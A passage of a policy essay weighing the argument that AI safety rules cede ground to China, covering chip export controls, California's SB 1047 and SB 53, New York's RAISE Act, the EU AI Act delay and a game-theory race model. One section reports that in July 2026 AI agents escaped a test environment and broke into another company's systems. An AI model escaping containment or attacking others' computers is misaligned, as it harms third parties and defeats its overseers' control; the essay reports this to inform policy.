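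Huang and Anthropic also disagree about China's capacity to produce AI chips. Huang says China has plenty of processors and memory. Anthropic says China can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Huang's strongest evidence is that Huawei has just had a record year and shipped millions of chips. However, Patel pointed out that Huawei's 910C has only a third to a half of the H200's performance.

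Huawei's output is projected to be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, which suggests that four years of protection have not put Huawei on course to catch up. The falling share does not mean that Huawei is shrinking, because its share would also halve if Nvidia doubled production and Huawei made as many chips as before. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, chose to cite this projection.

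### The arithmetic of added compute

In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026 under different policies, as Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States allowed sales to China of an advanced chip, as officials were then discussing, it would add only about twice as much. A more aggressive export policy would have given China the advantage.

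If the compute China adds without smuggling is counted as 1 unit, the United States adds 31. Smuggling raises China's total to about 3 units. Open sales raise it to between 11 and 16, depending on whether the exported chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers. Even if China would have made no chips of its own without the controls, an assumption that favors Huang's argument, it would still add at least 10 units with open sales. That is more than three times what it gets from smuggling and home production together under the controls. So on these projections the controls do not strengthen China in the short run, even though they help Huawei.

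Events in 2026 were closer to the smuggling case than to open sales. If each H200 cost about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in its best quarter would have been around 80,000 chips, while the largest American data centres each have hundreds of thousands.

The efficiency argument is harder to test. Alexander says Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, and that most claims to the contrary come from miscounting chips. He also thinks researchers in both countries were already trying as hard as they could to improve efficiency. Efficiency may still help explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones, along with distillation and American chips rented abroad. But finding better algorithms also takes compute, as Anthropic argues, and when Chinese developers publish an efficient method, American developers can use it on ten times as many chips.

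The claim about lost revenue looks weak for now. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But according to Technopolis News, Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia during Huang's absence, said that orders waiting for its newer chips would keep overall revenue from suffering. As long as customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can make, it can sell them the chips it would have sold to China. Alexander makes the same point when he compares chip sales to selling Russia rockets that America needed for itself. If demand for AI chips fell, the loss of China would hurt Nvidia much more.

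The two sides disagree mainly about which years matter most. When Patel talked about "a few critical years", Huang asked which years he meant. Alexander thinks China's effort to make its own chips will take a decade or more to pay off. If AI's most important advances come before then, denying China compute now is worth more than the help it gives Huawei. If the two countries are still competing on roughly equal terms in the 2040s, a strong Chinese chip industry that arrives a few years early could matter more than a temporary shortage. Huang may be right about the 2040s, but his argument gives little reason to sell China more chips if the next five years are decisive.

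### Opposing safety rules while favouring chip sales

Alexander accuses many opponents of safety rules of inconsistency. They say testing requirements would let China catch up, but some of them also want to sell China the chips it lacks. His main example is Sacks, who opposed safety regulation and worked to dismantle export controls. By Alexander's figures, safety rules would reduce the American advantage in compute from 10x to 9.8x, while open chip sales would reduce it to about 2x.

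He asks people who say that scarcity makes Chinese developers stronger whether America should adopt safety rules a hundred times stricter than anyone has proposed, since these would make its own developers short of compute too. He says they lose interest in the argument at that point. The question isn't entirely fair, because Chinese developers have a large home market that American companies struggle to enter. They can therefore survive a period of scarcity in which an American company would lose its customers. But anyone who gives this answer has accepted that scarcity hurts in the short run.

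Another, subtler argument for chip exports is that a very large American lead would frighten Beijing into making chips its top priority. Alexander replies that someone who wants to keep the lead small for this reason can't object that safety rules would make it smaller.

There are three reasonable defences of opposing safety rules while supporting chip sales. One is that the competition should be judged more by how much of the world uses American technology than by how many months ahead the best American model is. On that view, selling chips is a gain, and a rule that discourages American companies from releasing products is a loss. Huang holds roughly this view, and it is coherent. But it is a poor reason to oppose a testing law for a handful of rich developers, which would hardly affect how many countries buy American chips. It also doesn't fit Sacks's warning that a lead of only six to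 nine months was at risk, because anyone who measures the lead in months should worry more about chip sales than about paperwork.

Others may oppose both measures because they distrust government restrictions on business. They are consistent, but then China isn't their reason.

The best defence of opposing both safety laws and export controls is that compute matters less than people think. If China already has enough chips, and talent and speed decide who leads, then a law that slows American researchers could damage the American lead more than selling chips to their rivals would. Huang's claims about China's empty data centres and clever algorithms would, if true, support both positions. But this defence is an empirical claim, and chip smuggling and offshore training are strong evidence against it.

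Inconsistency, like self-interest, is a reason to doubt the speaker, but it doesn't refute the objection to testing laws. The charge also doesn't apply to some objectors, such as Krishnan, who leans towards keeping the chip controls.

### Could tighter controls pay for safety rules?

If chips affect the lead much more than testing does, a government could tighten chip controls to offset any delay from a testing law. An objector who relies on the remedy premise has to show that this wouldn't work.

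The projections from the Institute for Progress allow a rough test. They cover the compute each country adds in a year, but the lead depends on each country's total. Suppose the United States starts with 10 units of compute to China's 1 and doubles its total over the year. Suppose also that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of three to eight months, as recent measurements suggest, and that the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals.

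| Policy for one year | US compute added for each unit China adds | Ratio of totals after a year | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, no smuggling | 31 | 15 | 3.5 to 9.4 months |
| Controls, usual smuggling | 10 | 10 | 3 to 8 months |
| Open sales | about 2 | 3.3 | 1.6 to 4.2 months |

Ending smuggling would add two to six weeks to the lead in the first year. Opening sales would shorten it by one and a half to four months.

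On the same assumptions, safety rules that add 2 percent to the cost of training would shorten the lead by a day or two, so even modest progress against smuggling would offset them. Slowing all research by 5 percent, a high guess for such laws, would shorten the lead by about 18 days in a year. Ending smuggling would roughly offset that at the low end of the estimate and more than offset it at the high end, but it would not offset a law that made developers hold each model back for three months. So the remedy premise looks false for the laws that states have passed, but it could be true for a much stricter one.

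Unlike extra money, tighter controls can make up for lost time, because a rival with fewer chips slows down. But no government can stop all smuggling, and stopping half of it would make up for only one to three weeks. Alexander says that BIS has about $50 million a year for this work, which experts consider too little. Huang testified that no company could stop smuggling alone, and described Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia has developed to help detect it. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require its smaller cloud customers outside the United States to use the software. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills attached to the defence act, would make the government require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips.

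Tighter controls could also make China less willing to cooperate with the United States. Huang told Patel that research dialogue with China was probably the safest approach and that treating the country as an enemy had made such dialogue rare. According to Tang, Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. If controls prevented an agreement under which both countries tested their models, they would remove the best answer to the asymmetry premise. Anthropic, by contrast, believes that a large lead gives Washington more influence over Chinese safety practices. In the one recent case, BIS issued its rule on remote access three days before Trump met Xi, and the two still agreed to work on joint guardrails. This is encouraging but slight evidence that controls need not prevent cooperation.

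### When the control falls on an American model

In June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government used export law to block anyone who was not a US citizen from using the Mythos and Fable models made by Anthropic, an American developer. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a category for exporting model weights, but BIS had said it would not enforce that rule. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives its weights, so the directive went much further than a ban on exporting them.

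The competitiveness objection is stronger against the directive than against chip controls, because the directive gave Moonshot and DeepSeek a chance to win the customers Anthropic lost. Chinese open-weight models are a few months behind, and a foreign company that had just lost its American supplier might well decide that was close enough.

The directive had a real but limited security benefit. Models like Mythos can find and exploit software flaws, which is a good reason to keep them from hostile governments. But the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks in mid-2026, so the directive could keep those abilities from an attacker for about that long. A ban based on citizenship also treats a Canadian hospital the same as a Russian intelligence agency. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in one month than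 in all of 2025. Foreign defenders lose that kind of help under such a ban. A company willing to open thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says its Chinese competitors did, would probably also lie about its users' citizenship.

A narrower measure, such as checking the identity of customers who want the strongest hacking abilities and letting everyone else use the models with filters, could have kept most of the benefit. Someone who supports chip controls can therefore oppose the June directive without contradiction. Huang's warning about dependable supply also applies more directly to the directive than to the chip controls. Beijing wanted its own chip makers before 2022, but most foreign companies that use American models had no such plans, and a sudden ban gives them a reason to look for another supplier.

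## Testing and disclosure laws: what opponents predicted and what followed

In August 2024, California was close to passing SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and opponents were writing letters to stop it. Their letters contain some of the clearest predictions of how a testing law would affect American AI.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, warned Wiener on 7 August of a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI". In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she expected developers to stop releasing open models and saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. As evidence, she noted that Meta had just withheld its newest models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe.

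Two weeks later OpenAI told Wiener that a federal framework would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". A group of AI entrepreneurs and researchers predicted more bluntly, in an open letter quoted in the Taipei Times, that the bill would let "places like China take the lead in development of this powerful tool". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from eight business groups and think tanks, did not mention China. It cited Europe as a warning and said the bill would do "nothing to advance California's lead in AI and everything to undercut it".

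The bill would have made developers write safety protocols before they began training a large model, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. The eight groups correctly complained that parts of it went further than the EU's AI Act. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

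Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after opposition from Google, the open-source group Mozilla and eight Democrats in Congress, among others (Roll Call, 2024). In his veto message, he worried that a law covering only the most expensive models would give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. This concern supports covering more developers, which none of the opponents' letters had asked for.

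### The moratorium that failed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, presented it as a way to stay ahead of China. The bill offered no federal safety rules in exchange. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The moratorium would have blocked far more than frontier safety bills. *SB 53*, an analysis from the Wharton School, counts more than 100 AI laws that 38 states passed in about a year, most of them on consumer protection and bias. A senator could think that state testing laws would help China and still oppose the moratorium to protect a state's rules on deepfakes. The lopsided vote is therefore poor evidence of what senators thought about the competitiveness objection.

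### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose them, and others check them. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took this approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

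While the bill was pending, OpenAI's Chris Lehane raised the competitiveness objection with Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and "will benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry.

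But the same letter weakens the cost premise. Lehane said that OpenAI had just decided to sign the EU's code of practice, which "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, SB 53 would add little work for OpenAI beyond duplicate filings. Lehane proposed that California treat any developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California went part of the way. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, the state will accept compliance with comparable federal standards instead of duplicate filings.

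Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 53 burdened companies too much and would encourage other states to regulate too. The second prediction was correct. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the act "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027.

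| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the model's compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million (before the amendment, $10 million, then $30 million) |
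| Outside audits | Every year | Developers say whether they used any | The same |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train. SB 53 caps the penalty for such a violation at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

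The liability rules also changed. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause critical harm, which is why Lofgren feared for open models. SB 53 instead holds large developers to the safety frameworks they write themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

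Lawmakers dropped other provisions during drafting. They added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. An earlier version would also have made companies publish risk assessments for models they use only internally, which no major developer was doing at the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final law instead requires large developers to send the state a summary of those assessments every three months. A few changes made the rules stricter. SB 53 lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50 and added loss of control to the list of risks, and New York followed.

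New York's drafts also show how hard it is to regulate a foreign rival. An early version of RAISE covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, a provision CSIS thinks was probably a response to DeepSeek's R1. Lawmakers replaced it with California's definitions, under which most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold answers the objection about newcomers but worsens the asymmetry, because a specialist Chinese developer with low revenue and a very capable model escapes most of the law even when it sells in New York. Neither state required a developer to have its offices there, so a large Chinese company could fall under both laws, though Lehane may be right that it would ignore them.

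Illinois went further with SB 315, which the accounting firm KPMG (2026) describes as based on California's and New York's laws with some additional requirements. The main one requires large developers to have independent audits from 2028. This makes SB 315 the first American law to bring back a provision that opponents of SB 1047 had defeated.

### The first year of SB 53

It is hard to point to a covered developer that has left California or held back a model because of SB 53. American companies released frontier models throughout 2026, and by December they had regained most of the lead that Moonshot had briefly erased. The release restrictions that attracted attention had other causes. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April because the model could find software flaws, and in June the federal government blocked foreigners from using it.

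This counts against the prediction that SB 53 would drive companies away, but it is almost no evidence about the predictions in the letters of August 2024, which concerned a bill that never took effect. Lofgren could fairly say that SB 53 lacks the dangerous parts of that bill because people like her objected to them.

The first eleven months were also too short to reveal a modest slowdown. If SB 53 had slowed American research by 5 percent, the lead over China would now be about two weeks shorter. In July, two reasonable ways of measuring Kimi K3's lag gave answers more than three months apart. An effect that small could not be distinguished from measurement error or from the effects of new chip rules, a crackdown on distillation and the release dates of particular models.

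Better evidence is possible. Some of it would be visible from outside:

- A developer might launch a model across the United States but block users in California, or in New York after RAISE takes effect. This is the outcome Lofgren predicted, and it would be hard to hide.
- Developers might train models just below 10^26 operations, the point at which the laws begin to apply. Brookings mentions this worry about a cliff, though only developers well behind the leaders could do it.
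- The wait between training and release might lengthen once Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028.

The last of these requires information that only the companies have. SB 53 already makes developers publish a report on each new frontier model, and Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, lists the release date among the report's required contents. If California also required the dates on which training and safety testing ended, the public could see how long after training each model was released and whether safety testing delayed the release. This would add two lines to the report.

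The law's benefits were also hard to find in its first year. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death, injury or loss of property, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, also without being required to.

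Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill. SB 1047 would have applied to models still in training, which SB 53 mostly does not. It is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI's existing safeguards failed. The incident weakens one argument from 2024, when the eight groups told Newsom that the harms in question were "entirely theoretical". They were talking about mass casualties, which still have not happened, but an AI attacking another company's computers on its own would have sounded just as theoretical then.

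In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, with a duty to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would define those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A year earlier Lehane had warned that state rules would help China. OpenAI's change of position is some evidence that the first version of the law had not burdened it much. However, the company had just hacked another organisation, so it also had good reasons to look cooperative, and a duty on every developer would burden its American competitors as much as itself.

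In November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions accusations of deceptive safety claims. States could sue companies for nuisance and deception long before there were AI safety laws. A developer that defeats a testing law can still be sued after an accident, and may find it harder to plan for a judge's view of adequate safeguards than for a list of duties.

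Andreessen Horowitz's worry about precedent has held up better than the predictions about relocation. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws on AI auditors and to recommend policies on mandatory independent checks, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Most of SB 1047 was back under discussion within two years of its veto. This looks like Krishnan's ratchet, although Newsom acted two months after the break-in, and a governor without SB 53 already in law would have been under at least as much pressure to act.

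*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends the gradual approach. They argue that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. A disclosure law is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. They think California now needs stronger evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. The July break-in supports the call for fuller reports, because the law did not produce the most important evidence of its first year.

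### Europe's delay

European companies mostly fear that they will never catch up with American and Chinese ones, whereas the American objection is about losing a lead. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of the European argument in his 2024 report on competitiveness, which blamed the EU's slow growth partly on the burden of its digital rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In September Draghi called for a pause in the act's next stage, the rules on high-risk systems.

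In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, as part of a package to simplify digital law. The rules had been due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, they would apply once technical standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Systems built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices would have until August 2028. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both accepted those dates and made them fixed deadlines.

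More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the package, calling it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They argued that people turned down for a job or a loan by a biased system would go longer without protection, and that the label "simplification" hid this. The delay also helped companies that had waited to comply, but not competitors that had already paid to do so.

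The best reason for postponing the high-risk rules is that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, so companies would have had to guess. That problem would exist even if China and the United States had identical laws. It justifies waiting until the standards are finished, but not weakening the duties afterwards.

The delay does nothing to address the race for frontier models, because the EU left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The code of practice explains these duties, and its heaviest ones begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. The code also requires outside evaluations unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or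 the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Industry said this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group that drafted the code's provisions on reducing technical risks, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Developers have sometimes kept products out of Europe, though mostly before the code existed. When Meta did so in 2024, a case Lofgren cited, the main issue was data protection law and the company's use of Europeans' posts for training. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU about 12 weeks later. Since signing the code in 2025, OpenAI has been hiring in Dublin and Madrid. This doesn't prove that the code places no burden on developers, but a late European launch is a different problem from the one that worries Washington. The developer loses some weeks of European sales while its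 researchers carry on with the next model. The Europeans who wait for the product lose more. That gives them a good argument against their own laws, but it is a weak argument for Americans to use if their concern is China.

European developers such as France's Mistral have a stronger complaint. At home they compete under the same rules as foreign companies, but OpenAI can spread the fixed cost of compliance over customers around the world, while a European start-up usually sells to Europeans first. Exempting smaller companies or giving them free technical help would address that more directly than delaying the rules for everyone.

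### One national standard or none

Since the moratorium failed, American opponents of state AI laws have objected less to any single law and more to the number of them. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

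The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has answered each time that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No court has settled the matter. Alexander thought Colorado's law could do real damage in the contest with China. The state rewrote it in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued, and replaced many of its testing duties with duties to notify people.

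The complaint about differing laws has some merit. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, points out that Michigan's bill would cover any company that spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model, regardless of the amount of computing. If five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers would have to work out which models each law covers. Reason suggests that California's SB 53 could serve as a common template.

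So far, though, the frontier patchwork consists of three very similar laws. The other hundred or so state AI laws mostly concern different subjects. Where the three differ, a developer can follow the strictest, since reporting every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and an auditor's report prepared for Illinois can be shown to California. Brookings expects companies to do this, as many did with California's privacy law. KPMG thinks the three laws could become a national standard in practice.

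Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's safety programme costs $25 million a year and each state with its own law adds $500,000 for lawyers, forms and separate filings. Three states would add $1.5 million, or 6 percent, while all 50 would add $25 million, as much as the programme itself. On these figures, the argument about the cost of separate state laws is weak today but could become strong if many more states passed them. Delays would add up faster than paperwork if several states required approval before release and each started its review only when the previous one had finished, but none of the three laws requires approval.

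The patchwork argument supports a single national standard, but it does not justify having no standard. The 2025 moratorium would have removed the differences between state laws by removing the laws, so it was unclear whether its supporters objected to the differences or to the duties the laws imposed. A fair way to find out is to offer them demanding uniform rules.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, came close to making that offer. They published a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI,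 Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. No state requires as much. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours because of the preemption, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan have also sponsored a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, presumably including the kind Bonta used against OpenAI. In November Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her version now has a better chance.

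A federal floor would not satisfy someone who sincerely objects to the patchwork, since each state could still pass its own stricter law. A ceiling would, but it would also stop states from improving their laws. If Congress had made SB 53 the ceiling in 2025, California could not now extend its reporting rules to models in training, an extension OpenAI itself has asked for. One compromise is a federal ceiling that expires after two or three years, so that Congress has to review the findings of the audits and incident reports. Someone who wants uniform rules could accept that, and someone who objects to a three-year ceiling with audits but liked a ten-year ceiling without them is objecting to the audits.

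## Company safety commitments and the pressure of rivals

A safety promise binds only the company that makes it. Suppose a developer finishes a model and holds it back for two months of extra tests while a competitor releases one that is about as good. Some customers switch, so the developer loses revenue, buys fewer chips and trains a weaker model next time. It may lose influence too, because researchers like to work on the best models and officials like to consult the people who build them. If this happens several times, the company is in a poor position to get its rivals to take more care.

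This is a good argument about how far a company can hold back alone, but a poor one against safety measures in general. The asymmetry premise is true of almost every voluntary promise, since rivals haven't made the same one. The closeness premise is usually true too, because the leading American developers are often only weeks apart. But the remedy premise tends to fail, because a law or an agreement can give every developer the same duty, and a company that says it cannot hold back alone has given a reason for such a rule.

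### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model allows any number of teams, but two are enough to see how it works.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

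A team that wins and succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and the loser then gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0 the teams don't mind which of them succeeds, and at e = 1 each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much dropping precautions helps a team relative to raising its capability. At μ = 1, dropping every precaution helps as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. At μ = 2, it helps only as much as covering half that range.

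Suppose each team knows both teams' capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. That gives the follower almost a 20 percent chance of success, while letting the leader win would give it nothing, so it takes the risk. The follower has a reason to undercut the leader until the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's level would be 0.6.

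The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. The paper therefore recommends encouraging groups to merge, though antitrust law may make that difficult for companies.

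These results depend heavily on the assumption that one winner takes the whole prize. If the loser can release a similar product four months later and keep most of its customers, as often happens in AI, it has much less reason to take safety risks.

The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. Testing and disclosure seem to slow large developers only a little, and where skimping on safety gains little speed, μ is high and the race is fairly safe. A long delay before release slows them much more, so the model describes pauses better than it describes testing and disclosure.

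The model is too optimistic in that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a careless developer in third place can also release something dangerous.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety levels separately and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention that coordination could move the teams away from this outcome. An agreement would need some way to check each team's precautions. Their warning about information concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't apply to these checks. Evaluators working inside a company would see both its precautions and its capabilities, so what they report to competitors would matter.

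Enmity is also the ratio B/A from the break-even condition. A team loses 1 in a disaster and e if a rival succeeds, so e is the harm of losing the lead divided by the harm of the disaster. The paper leaves out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. To say that losing to China would be worse than the accident a law might prevent is to claim a value above 1. Between two American companies, even a value of 1 is hard to believe, since few engineers at OpenAI can think that a safe and successful Google model would be as bad as a catastrophe.

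### If we don't build it, someone else will

A company can also argue that holding back is pointless because somebody else will go ahead anyway, as Altman wrote about AI and Google in 2015. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this as a moral argument in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly says that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

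Glover points out that the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" would excuse almost anything, since someone will always take a job as a hired killer. Yet he finds it hard to refute if only consequences matter. The usual reply, asking what would happen if everyone did the same, doesn't help because an accurate description of the act has to include the fact that another scientist would take the job, so refusing still changes nothing.

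Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something more useful, and his refusal may make the work a little less respectable among colleagues. Taking the job while privately disapproving of it can also damage his honesty and self-respect. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people see a currency losing buyers, they become less willing to buy it, and it falls faster. But he admits that, despite these side effects, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

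AI companies are rarely in the obscure scientist's position. When a leading developer relaxes or keeps a safeguard, its competitors notice and some follow, so a spiral in either direction is a real possibility. Glover's warning that nobody can predict where a spiral will start also applies.

The argument also assumes full replacement, in which someone else does the same thing at the same time. Glover does not discuss partial or delayed replacement, which is more common in AI. Suppose a model with weak safeguards allows one serious crime a month for a year, until better defences make it useless to criminals.

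- If a rival releases an equally dangerous model on the same day, holding back prevents nothing. There are 12 crimes either way.
- If the rival's model arrives three months later, holding back prevents three crimes.
- If the rival's model arrives on the same day but is only half as useful to criminals, holding back prevents six.
- If it arrives three months later and is half as useful, holding back prevents seven or eight.

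The argument that "someone else will" release the same capability holds only if a rival would do so at about the same time. If the rival is months behind, holding back gives defenders time to fix software or train staff. A lead of only a week gives them little time, so holding back makes little difference.

A scientist who takes the only vacancy at a chemical weapons laboratory keeps someone else out of the job, but a developer that releases a model doesn't keep a rival's model off the market. Both models are then available, and a criminal who fails to get past one company's filters can try the other's. To show that its release makes no difference, a company would have to show that the rival's model already gives criminals everything they could get from the company's own model.

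Glover's principle of divisibility concerns harms that seem too small to count. In his story, 100 armed bandits each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody notices the loss of a single bean, but the villagers are just as hungry. Under Glover's principle, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. Similarly, if ten developers each add a risk too small to measure, none of them can treat its own share as zero. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on Glover's paper, adds that leaving one's share to others might be unfair even if it burdens nobody, an idea to which Glover is less sympathetic.

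A stronger version of the company's argument is that its replacement would be worse. If a careful developer leaves, its staff and customers go to a careless one, and the harm goes up. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person can let a lie come into the world as long as it does not come through him. Glover thinks that someone who follows this principle at other people's expense may care too much about keeping his own hands clean. On that view, a careful company should sometimes stay in the race. But the argument works only while the company is more careful than its competitors, and it gives no reason to drop the precautions that make it so.

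### How the objection entered company policy

Some developers have written the objection into their own rules as a conditional commitment, a safety promise that binds only while rivals do something comparable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example. The framework says that a model with "High" capability, meaning that it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. The April 2025 version added that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would

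- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had actually changed
- say publicly that it was making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
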